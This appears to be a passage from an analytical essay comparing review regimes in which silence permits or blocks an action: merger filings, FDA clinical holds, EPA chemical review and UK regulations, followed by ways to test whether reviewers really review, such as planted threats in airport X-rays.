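If two of ten equal companies in a market merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If two of three equal companies merge, it rises by about 2,200.

Among reported deals, the FTC almost never required a divestiture when the deal barely changed market concentration, but it required one in nearly 90% of cases where the market would have become highly concentrated. Among deals exempt from reporting, the divestiture rate was close to zero even when the purchase created a monopoly.

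Wollmann found no link between a deal's size and the divestiture rate among reported deals. This is evidence that the FTC doesn't challenge reported deals more often just because they are bigger. The threshold also separates deals that are otherwise similar. If clinics sell for $4 million each and the threshold is $75 million, a company can buy a chain of 18 clinics without reporting it, but must report buying a chain of 20.

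The nearly 90% figure is close to a catch rate, which researchers can seldom measure outside a seeded test. However, the FTC also uses the HHI to decide which deals to oppose, so the figure could show only that officials apply their own rule consistently. Patients' health is a more independent test. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, the survival rate fell two percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients admitted to hospital rose four points from 64%. Among reported deals, the working paper found no relationship between predicted concentration and patients' health, as one would expect if the FTC had stopped the harmful ones.

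Wollmann then estimated what would have happened if companies had been required to report every dialysis deal. His model assumes that the exempt deals would face the same enforcement rates as the reported ones, and that companies would not attempt deals the FTC would probably oppose. The benefits, mainly from longer lives, come to about $2.1 billion over the period, and the extra cost to the agency is about $10 million. The 2021 version gave benefits of $3.6 billion to $4.7 billion and costs of up to $49 million. In both versions, the benefits are at least 70 times the costs, but neither counts what companies would spend preparing the extra filings.

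How far the result extends beyond dialysis is an open question, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann then worked. His 2019 study covered the whole economy and found more mergers between competitors after Congress raised the reporting threshold. But it counted companies as competitors if they belonged to the same broad industry group, a much looser definition than a court would use. It also did not measure how the mergers affected customers, an objection raised in Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. The dialysis study measured those effects for one industry.

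### Is it the notice or the delay that matters?

Wollmann concludes that a lack of timely information limits enforcement. His comparison cannot fully establish this, because when a deal is exempt, the agency gets no notice and the companies also do not have to wait.

The effects of notice and of the waiting period are hard to separate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the FTC hears about 5% of harmful exempt deals before they close and stops 90% of those, or 4.5% of the total. Now suppose it hears about all of them, but only after closing, and can undo 5%. The results are almost the same, but in the first case earlier notice would solve most of the problem, while in the second the agency mainly needs the companies to wait.

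Barrios and Wollmann studied notice without a delay. A company listed on a US stock exchange must publish a report promptly after completing a purchase worth at least 10% of its own assets. Antitrust officials read such reports, so publication could expose a deal they would otherwise have missed. Among deals exempt from HSR reporting, Barrios and Wollmann compared purchases just above and just below the 10% line. Just above it, the share of purchases with such a report was 34% higher, and the share involving two companies in the same industry was 11% lower. The same-industry share did not fall at the line among deals that the companies had already reported to the antitrust agencies.

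Publicity therefore seems to deter some mergers between rivals even when the government learns of them only after they close, because officials can still sue. But this evidence is about which deals companies attempt, and doesn't show how often officials can undo a completed one. According to the FTC, courts before 1976 often refused to separate merged companies even when the agency could show that the merger was illegal.

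| | The action has to wait | The action takes effect at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A responsible reviewer is told** | Reported mergers: the FTC required divestitures in nearly 90% of the most concentrating dialysis deals | Mergers published after closing: fewer purchases of rivals, but hard to undo |
| **No responsible reviewer is told** | Synthetify: seven-day votes, and nobody objected | Exempt dialysis mergers: almost no divestitures |

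The examples in the table come from different fields and are not an experiment, but they suggest that a delay adds little if no responsible person knows about it, and that prompt notice is much more useful while the action is still pending.

### The duty to report

A company with a harmful deal has a reason not to file, so the notice is reliable only if hiding a deal is risky. The maximum penalty is $53,088 for each day of a violation, or about $19 million a year. The agencies look for unreported deals in the news and hear about others from competitors, customers and suppliers. In fiscal 2025 they received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed and brought three lawsuits seeking penalties. In one, the DOJ accuses the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents and sometimes not filing at all. The penalty in that case could exceed $650 million.

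Two purchases by Edwards Lifesciences, a heart valve maker, show the difference a filing can make. In July 2024, Edwards bought JC Medical, which was developing a device to treat a leaking heart valve, without filing. The FTC alleged that the companies had structured the deal to avoid review. Edwards paid $115 million, just below the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and separately invested $25 million. The companies settled in July 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC called the penalty its largest ever for a failure to file, according to HaystackID's *July HSR Reported Transactions Climb to 233* (2026).

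Within a day of closing that deal, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, a competitor of JC Medical, for $945 million, far above the threshold. The FTC sued in August 2025, a court blocked the deal, and the companies abandoned it. The FTC thus stopped the larger purchase before it closed, whereas the penalty for the smaller one came two years after closing.

### The surge of 2021

In fiscal 2021 the number of reported deals more than doubled to 3,520. The FTC's figures show how the two agencies responded.

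| Fiscal year | Deals reported | FTC second requests | DOJ second requests | Total | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,111 | 26 | 19 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 30 | 31 | 61 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 23 | 25 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 43 | 23 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 26 | 11 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 30 | 29 | 59 | 3.0% |
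| 2025 | 2,006 | 20 | 21 | 41 | 2.1% |

The agencies issued 66 second requests in 2021, more than in any other year of the decade, but the share of deals that received one fell by more than a third. At the 2020 rate, they would have issued about 104. The FTC nearly doubled its number from 2020, while the DOJ issued slightly fewer. In 2022 the FTC's number fell back to 25, although the agencies received almost as many filings as in 2021. Staff may have been busy with long investigations that had started the year before.

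In August 2021 Holly Vedova, who led the FTC's competition bureau, announced that the agency could not fully investigate some deals before their waiting periods ended. The FTC began sending the companies in those deals a standard letter to warn them that its investigation was still open, that it might later find the deal illegal, and that they would be closing it at their own risk.

The HSR Act had always allowed the agencies to sue after the waiting period, so the letters did not change the law. They also gave staff no more time to review a merger before it closed. They may have discouraged companies that feared a lawsuit, but a company that went ahead was in much the same position as one that merged before 1976, because a court might be reluctant to undo a completed merger.

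FTC commissioner Christine Wilson objected that the letters undermined the certainty Congress had meant the deadlines to provide. Another commissioner, Noah Phillips, argued that the agency's new policies acted as a tax on mergers in general, including harmless ones. Both had also opposed a February 2021 decision to suspend early termination, the practice of ending the wait early for deals that raise no concerns. The agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests for early termination among deals filed in fiscal 2020, but only five of 1,345 in fiscal 2022. Hundreds of harmless deals therefore waited longer, without any obvious gain in scrutiny of the harmful ones.

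We cannot tell from the second-request figures alone how many harmful deals got through. The extra deals may have been less worrying than usual, in which case a lower rate would have been appropriate. The rate was only 2.2% in 2018 and 2.1% in 2025, when the number of filings was ordinary, so it varies for reasons other than workload. One reason could be a change of leadership. The law firm Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) notes that fiscal 2025 covered the end of the Biden administration and the first months of the second Trump administration. But the FTC had stated that it could not finish some investigations, which is stronger evidence of strain than any of these rates.

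The pressure on agency staff may be returning. HaystackID reports that filings for fiscal 2026 passed 2,000 with two months left in the year, while the agencies' combined antitrust spending had fallen by about 10% in fiscal 2025. In July 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would return to targeted second requests, in which staff can first ask for the documents most likely to settle the matter. They may then close the investigation or narrow the rest of the request.

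### How much information does a first check need?

On 10 February 2025, the agencies began using a longer HSR form. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down New HSR Form* (2026), it added 20 categories of documents and information, including more about the companies' ownership and the markets in which they compete. The FTC (2026) explains that the form was meant to help staff identify harmful deals sooner and decide more quickly whether to issue a second request.

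Business groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026. The court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not shown that the benefits justified the cost, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*. The FTC estimated that the new form cost about three times as much to complete as the old one. Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update* puts the annual cost to companies at about $139.3 million, based on the 3,514 filings of fiscal 2023.

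The FTC had argued that second requests are also expensive, costing an average of $4.3 million each and adding almost eight months. At that price, the form would have to prevent about 32 second requests a year to pay for itself. The agencies issued only 37 in fiscal 2023, so avoiding second requests could hardly justify the form on its own. The case for it depends on whether it helps officials catch harmful mergers they would otherwise miss, and on how much those mergers would cost the public.

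Staff no longer receive the extra categories of information unless a company chooses to use the new form. The old form, which they still receive, covers the companies' owners, subsidiaries and revenue by industry. The companies must also hand over studies of the deal prepared for their senior managers and directors. The 30-day wait and the power to issue a second request have not changed.

The agencies consider the old form inadequate for modern mergers. Yet it was in use throughout the period Wollmann studied, when the FTC stopped most of the harmful dialysis deals reported to it. Dialysis may be an unusually easy case, since officials can see from the clinics' addresses which ones compete. A merger between two software companies may threaten competition in a product that neither yet sells, and revenue figures would not reveal that.

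The year the new form was in use does not settle the question either, because the administration had changed only weeks before the form took effect. Mondaq's *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026 and that the agencies aimed to propose a revised form by then.

### When superiors overrule the reviewer

A deal can receive a proper first check and still avoid an in-depth investigation. The DOJ let Compass and Anywhere, two of the largest US estate agencies, proceed with a $1.6 billion merger without a second request. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Gail Slater, then head of the DOJ's antitrust division, had wanted an in-depth investigation, but Compass appealed to officials above her.

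If that account is right, the reviewer noticed the deal, thought it might be harmful and treated it as her responsibility, but could not use the power to extend the wait. In the annual statistics, such a deal looks the same as one that raised no concerns.

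## If the reviewer says nothing, should the action go ahead?

The silence rule determines who is worse off when a reviewer does nothing. A merger can go ahead if the reviewer doesn't respond, which leaves the people it may harm unprotected. An action that needs approval through a permission prompt stays blocked until someone responds, so whoever is waiting for it is delayed.

### How the FDA reviews a new drug trial

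In the United States, a company or university that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must usually file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. According to IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), from a think tank that favours faster trials, an application runs from a few hundred to a few thousand pages. It has four parts:

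- administrative information;
- laboratory and animal studies of the drug's effects and toxicity;
- details of how the applicant, called the sponsor, makes the drug and checks its quality;
- the plan for the trial and material for the doctors who will run it.

An FDA manual (1998) lists a medical officer, chemist, pharmacologist, microbiologist and statistician among the members of the team that reviews an application, along with a project manager who coordinates the work.

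A clinical hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can impose one on an early (Phase 1) trial for any of these reasons:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running it are not qualified.
- The brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
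- The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

The FDA can also stop a later trial if its design clearly cannot meet its stated aims.

Reviewers can stop a trial because information is missing, without proving that it is dangerous. But in most DAOs, a proposal with a one-letter description can still pass.

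A hold also reverses the silence rule, so the trial cannot begin until the FDA says that it may. The sponsor must first answer every objection in writing. A division director usually orders the hold, and can do so by telephone, with a written explanation due within 30 days. A reviewer who finds a problem on the last day can therefore still stop the trial.

### How many trials does the FDA stop?

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) received 1,410 first applications in fiscal 2013. It put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days, about four times the share of eligible mergers that received a second request in fiscal 2025. The most common reasons were problems with manufacturing or quality control, followed by problems with the trial plan and then the toxicity data.

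More than half of the 125 applications became active within a year. The sponsors may have corrected serious faults, or some of the holds may have been unnecessary. The 8.9% is the share of applications that reviewers stopped, so it also doesn't show how many dangerous trials they missed.

The clinical hold rate has varied widely at the FDA's other main review centre, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies. It fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 22%, then 13%, then 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official attributed the fall to earlier meetings with sponsors, staff training and new procedures for imposing holds. Earlier meetings probably led to better applications, but the new procedures could also mean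 that reviewers now allow trials they would once have stopped.

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that holds at CDER rose from 234 in fiscal 2018 to 380 in fiscal 2022. Of those 380, 121 were partial holds, which stopped only some of the work. The totals appear to include holds on trials already under way, so they cannot be compared directly with the 125 from fiscal 2013.

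Some holds may reflect a shortage of time. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA associate commissioner, told the Pink Sheet that the agency's questions often arrive at the end of the 30 days, and described a suspicion that reviewers use them to get more time. Peter Marks, then director of CBER, acknowledged that workload contributed to the number of holds there. An overloaded FDA reviewer can therefore err on the side of stopping a trial, which costs the sponsor money but protects the participants. A DAO member who runs out of time to read a payload usually cannot stop it as a precaution.

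### Why silence here usually means that somebody looked

The FDA assigns each application to a team when it arrives. CDER's staff manual makes reviewers responsible for reading what sponsors submit and raising critical safety concerns even if the sponsor asks no question, though staff will follow the manual's principles "as resources permit" (FDA, *Good Review Management Principles and Practices for Effective IND Development and Review*, 2013). CDER stops about one application in 11, so its reviewers must be reading a good many of them.

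Silence is weak evidence of a review. Suppose reviewers read half of all applications and stop 9% of those they read. Of every 1,000 applications, 500 go unread and 455 are read and passed, so 52% of the trials that get no response were never reviewed. If reviewers read 99%, the figure is about 1%. Both figures are close to the share of all applications that went unread. An outsider can trust the silence only if they have another reason to believe that staff read nearly everything.

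In practice, the FDA often tells the sponsor the result. BGTC's *IND maintenance*, part of a guide for gene therapy developers, tells sponsors to expect a letter after 30 days, such as one headed "Study May Proceed". But Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*, a 2026 report on an industry-funded meeting, describes sponsors who received no letter and had to justify this to investors, and some hospitals that refused to start a trial without one. The FDA had also occasionally raised concerns after the 30 days. The participants asked for a timely notice in every case.

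The US health department (HHS) plans something similar for changes to a trial already filed. Sponsors often do not have to wait for the FDA before making these changes, but many hesitate because they cannot tell whether anyone has read them. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), an online tracker will show when staff have reviewed a change and decided that no action is needed. The default would stay the same, but sponsors could tell whether the FDA had chosen not to object or had not reviewed the change.

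### Australia's notification route

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor tells the national regulator about a trial, but the regulator does not assess the data at that stage. Its silence therefore does not show whether the trial is safe. A human research ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics instead, and the trial cannot go ahead without its approval.

American trials also need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, so they face both silence rules. If the FDA does nothing for 30 days, the trial can go ahead as far as the FDA is concerned, but it still has to wait for the board's approval. These boards often start only after the FDA has finished. HHS estimates that their approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months.

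IFP estimates that a typical drug takes 26.5 months to go from selection to its first human dose in the United States and 19 months in Australia. The estimate relies heavily on interviews with people in the industry. Most of the difference arises before the sponsor files anything, because American sponsors prepare much more manufacturing data. Mikhail, the acting director of CBER, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that sponsors fear the FDA will put their trial on hold, and routinely send more than it needs. A reviewer's power to stop a trial can therefore cause delay even when the reviewer doesn't use it.

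IFP also argues that the Australian system is just as safe, since the country has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the trials were not first tests in people. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which gives a similar total for 2006 to 2020, reports that the early-stage share rose from 9% to 40% over that period.

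Disasters in early trials are also too rare for a simple count to show much. Suppose one early trial in 2,000 causes a catastrophic injury under strict review, and looser review doubles the risk. In 4,000 trials, we would expect two such injuries under strict review and four under looser review. But there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer under looser review.

### The American reforms of 2026

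In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress to create an optional, faster route for certain Phase 1 trials that already have relevant data, which the Reagan-Udall Foundation describes as a notification pathway. In June HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to keep early trials in the country, which includes a pilot for faster applications. The law firm Ropes & Gray says the two proposals are markedly different despite their similar names.

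The pilot does not change the silence rule. A sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical centre or a contract research company, and the FDA comments on parts of the application as they become ready. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the 30-day clock starts only when the application is complete. The FDA accepted requests to join until 30 October. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that the first trial applications would follow in 2027.

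Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Jake Auchincloss has drafted a bill that would test letting certified outside organisations decide whether lower-risk trials may start, according to the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026). Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the House Appropriations Committee's encouragement to the FDA to test an Australian-style system and a similar pilot proposed by Senator Bill Cassidy.

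Supporters argue that a faster first trial lets a small company find out whether its drug works before its money runs out. They also think reviewers who meet often with sponsors can ask for only the data that a small, short trial needs. IFP worries that the pilot could add another layer of review, since the FDA still examines every application.

The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposes the pilot as first proposed. The non-profit argues that the FDA has not shown its 30-day review to be a major barrier. IFP and HHS also place most of the delay elsewhere. The centre's main objection is that sponsors may pay the institutions that advise them. An institution that wants repeat business has a reason to play down a warning sign, and it might also run the trial or the ethics review. The centre wants different people to do each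 of these jobs and the FDA alone to decide whether a trial may start.

This objection is stronger against the Auchincloss draft than against the pilot. In the pilot, a biased adviser can still send the FDA a misleading application, but the FDA's own team reads it. If outside organisations made the decision, the FDA's silence would no longer protect anyone, and safety would depend on how independent those organisations were.

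The FDA's own review may also be weakening. The Reagan-Udall Foundation notes concern about a roughly 20% cut in the agency's workforce, and the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* shows 1,960 new applications in 2025, well above the 2013 figure. FDA leaders expect AI and centralised functions to make up for the lost staff. If they are wrong, reviewers may impose more holds to gain time, or they may read less carefully and let more trials through, which would not show up in the number of holds.

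### When Congress reversed the rule for new chemicals

The United States used to treat a reviewer's silence as permission to make a new industrial chemical, but it no longer does. Under a 1976 law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making or importing a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days, but if it took no action by the deadline, the company could start. EPA staff screened the notices, but companies did not have to test a chemical before filing, and most notices contained no health data. The EPA acted to reduce the risks of about one new chemical in ten.

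Since June 2016 the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a finding. If the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may proceed. If the EPA finds that the chemical may pose such a risk, or that it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that limits the risk. The company can no longer start because the EPA missed its deadline, though the EPA may have to refund the company's fee.

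Restrictions and delays both became much more common. The number of cases under review roughly doubled to about 600 by January 2017. That August the EPA announced that it had cleared the backlog, meaning that the number was back to its usual level of around 300. But from 2017 to 2022 it typically finished fewer than one review in ten within 90 days.

The queue also put pressure on reviewers. In 2021 several EPA scientists alleged that managers had pushed them to play down the hazards of new chemicals. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2024 that managers had retaliated against three of them for disagreeing about the science.

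The new silence rule does not account for all of the extra restrictions or delays, because the same law also changed the safety standard, barred the EPA from weighing costs when it judges risk, and gave it more work on chemicals already in use. But the rule did make neglect visible, because an application that nobody had time to study now ran late while the applicant waited impatiently for a decision. Before 2016, the chemical would have gone on the market anyway.

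### Regulations that stand unless Parliament objects

British ministers make many detailed rules through statutory instruments, a form of law that does not need a full Act of Parliament. Most that go before Parliament follow the negative procedure, under which the instrument stands unless either House votes to annul it, normally within 40 days. Long parliamentary breaks don't count toward the 40 days, whereas they do count toward the notice period for American arms sales. But the instrument may take effect before the 40 days are over, so the objection period is not always a delay window.

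The House of Commons last annulled an instrument in October 1979, on paraffin prices, and the House of Lords last did so in February 2000, on election expenses in London. But a joint committee does check whether instruments are properly drafted and within the minister's powers, and a Lords committee examines their policy.

The procedure's weak step is Parliament's power to stop an instrument. Any member of the Commons can propose an annulment, but the government controls most of the timetable and does not have to allow a debate. If it does allow one, it usually has the votes to win. The Lords have the legal power to annul but seldom use it against the elected House. The procedure is therefore close to useless for blocking a regulation that the government wants, but it has more effect than the number of annulments suggests, because committee criticism can lead a minister to correct or withdraw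 an instrument.

### Hidden neglect or a visible queue

An invented example shows why the choice of rule matters. An office receives 120 applications a month, 5% of them harmful, and has time to review 100 properly. A proper review catches 90% of the harmful ones. Over a year, it receives 1,440 applications, 72 of them harmful, and properly reviews 1,200 chosen at random.

| Silence rule and response | Harmful actions let through | Applications waiting after a year |
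|---|---|---|
| Silence permits | 18 | 0 |
| Silence blocks, reviewers keep their pace | 6 | 240 |
| Silence blocks, reviewers hurry and catch 80% | 14 | 0 |
| Silence blocks, reviewers hurry and catch 70% | 22 | 0 |

If actions go ahead when the reviewer says nothing, 12 of the 18 harmful ones get through because nobody looked at them. The office has no backlog and meets every deadline, so its managers may not realise that it is short of staff. If actions must wait for the reviewer's approval, the managers can see the shortage from the backlog, but 240 applicants are left waiting, 228 of whom have done nothing wrong. The applicants' complaints push the office to hire more people or to approve faster.

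Even if reviewers approve applications faster when silence blocks them, blocking is still better than letting unanswered applications go ahead, as long as reviewers catch more than 75% of the harmful ones. Below that rate, blocking lets more harm through, because hurried reviewers miss problems in applications they would otherwise have read properly. Claude Code's permission prompts are an extreme example of this risk, since users approve more than 90% of them.

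The comparison also depends on which applications go unread. An office that sorts its cases by risk first, as the merger agencies do, can let the least risky ones pass and spend its time on the rest. If only two of the 240 unread applications were harmful, a rule that treats silence as approval would let nine harmful ones through, two unread and seven missed in review. Hurried reviewers with an 80% catch rate would miss more than that.

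Letting an action go ahead when the reviewer says nothing is therefore easier to defend when staff reliably sort every case, can stop the clock if they need more information, and deal with actions that can be reversed. The FDA meets the first two conditions fairly well, though an injury in a trial may be permanent. Blocking the action until the reviewer approves it makes more sense when a single mistake would do serious harm and the applicants can wait without much difficulty. Congress now faces this choice for the most advanced AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before release, while two rival proposals would let the government block dangerous models without a general approval requirement, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

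## How can one tell whether a review is real?

Outsiders can often see how many actions reviewers stop, but not how many harmful ones they miss. The two invented reviewers in the table each receive 1,000 actions, 30 of them harmful, and have the same stop rate but very different catch rates.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 30 | 3 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0 | 27 |
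| Stop rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |

Someone who blocked 30 actions at random would catch about one harmful action, so Reviewer B is only slightly better than chance.

The stop rate does limit how high the catch rate can be. A reviewer who blocks 30 actions cannot catch more than 30 harmful ones, so if 300 of the 1,000 are harmful, the catch rate is at most 10%. In general,

catch rate ≤ stop rate ÷ share of actions that are harmful

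A low stop rate can show that a review is poor if harmful actions are known to be common, but it can't confirm that a review is good, because the actions the reviewer blocked might all have been harmless.

Experts can estimate how many harmful actions got through by re-examining a random sample of the approved ones. Suppose a reviewer blocks 30 actions, 25 of them harmful, and experts find four harmful actions in a sample of 200 from the 970 approved. This implies about 19 misses, so the reviewer caught about 57% of the harmful actions. But with only four misses in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from about a third to four fifths. The experts may also miss the same things as the reviewer, especially if they rely on the same screen.

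### Time per item

In many US states, an insurance company's doctor must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. The refusal is the pending action and the doctor is the reviewer. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures come from company documents that the news organisation ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum.

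A Cigna algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. Doctors then signed refusals for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former doctor said 50 refusals took 10 seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 80 full-time doctors.

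Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reports that two members later sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

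Nobody can study a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors added little judgement of their own. It does not show how many refusals were wrong, since the algorithm may often have been right. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, but an independent reviewer found that the test had been necessary. Counting successful appeals would not reveal the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

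An average can also hide a few real reviews. If doctors spent 0.2 seconds on 99% of claims and 100 seconds on the other 1%, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. The full distribution of times is more informative, particularly if the harder cases took longer.

Long review times are much weaker evidence of a real review than short ones are of a cursory one. A reviewer may open an item and leave the desk, and if a manager sets a minimum time, people will learn to wait before they click.

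### Overrides of a computer's suggestion

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The program calculated a score from 24 items, eight of them already in the job centre's records and the rest mostly from an interview. It put about a third of people in the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska).

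Counsellors had several reasons not to change the result. They had to justify any change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They were also short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in 2015 about 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes or less.

Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one profile, which means that many of them knew how. If each had handled 234 profiles, and every profile had the same 0.58% chance of being changed, about 74% would have changed at least one. The actual share was lower, which suggests that some counsellors overrode the program much more readily than others, although uneven workloads could explain part of the gap.

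*Profiling the unemployed* (HIIG, 2018) reports that the computer's decision was final for many clerks, but that others adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. They could do this without an override because they decided how to ask the questions and which preset answers to tick. One counsellor found no option for homelessness and sometimes ticked "too much competition" instead. The override rate therefore understates the staff's influence. It also doesn't show whether they used that influence well, since some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

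Some regulators treat frequent overrides as a sign of real review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that overriding an algorithm's advice often makes decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in jail. A target for overrides could also lead reviewers to reject good suggestions to look independent.

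A better measure is whether reviewers override the computer's suggestions more often when they are wrong. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare staff had overridden many of an algorithm's errors. This comparison requires knowing which suggestions were wrong.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports solve this problem by planting errors. A system called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the security screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image.

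In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. Airports use such systems partly to counter the prevalence effect.

The share of false threats that screeners caught rose over the four years to around 90%. Practice or better training may have improved their detection, but they may also have come to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The study could not separate these explanations and had no comparison group working without false threats, so it does not show how much the system improves detection.

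The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items, a lower share than for the projected images. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The projected images are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats the screeners would catch.

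### How many test items are enough?

The answer depends on whether the organisation wants to measure the catch rate or compare individual reviewers.

Suppose reviewers miss a share *m* of harmful items, and each test is independent. The chance that they miss none of *n* planted items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

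*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Planted items, none missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A reviewer who catches all ten planted items could still miss a quarter of such items in the long run. That figure applies to real threats only if the planted items are equally hard to spot.

Comparing individuals takes many more tests, because luck can hide a small difference in skill. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reaching 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 tests per screener. For decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests, and ideally 0.9, which took 481. Screeners needed more tests as they improved, because people who all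 catch nearly everything are hard to rank.

An airport can collect this many results because each screener sees thousands of bags. A DAO's veto holder who receives one proposal a week would need about 33 years to see 50 planted ones at the airport's rate of 2.9%. Even if one proposal in ten were planted, it would take almost ten years. Organisations with few pending actions could combine results from several reviewers, but this gives only the group's average. Anthropic's study of permission prompts has the same limit because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

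### When reviewers recognise the test

Planted items measure the wrong skill if reviewers can tell them apart from real ones. Some threats projected into X-ray images of baggage look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything around it. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search for threats in 600 images from an airport's system. About one threat image in six had such a visible flaw. The researchers estimated that without these flaws the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

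The choice of bag made a much larger difference. The system often put threats in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, where they were easy to see. When the researchers left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, an obviously destructive command planted in a permission prompt may be easier to catch than one an attacker has disguised.

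Testing can also lead screeners to miss real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats in test images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no test image is present. They recommend frequent covert tests as well, so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

The airport's data also lacked a usable false alarm rate, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for signs of a problem. Measuring performance on such a task requires harmless items as well as harmful ones.

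### Comparing cases that escaped review

An organisation can also compare what happens after reviewed actions with what happens after similar ones that nobody reviewed. Such a comparison was possible for dialysis mergers because companies did not have to report some of them, and patients fared worse after the exempt deals that reduced competition most. This method measures actual harm and can include deterrence, which planted items do not measure.

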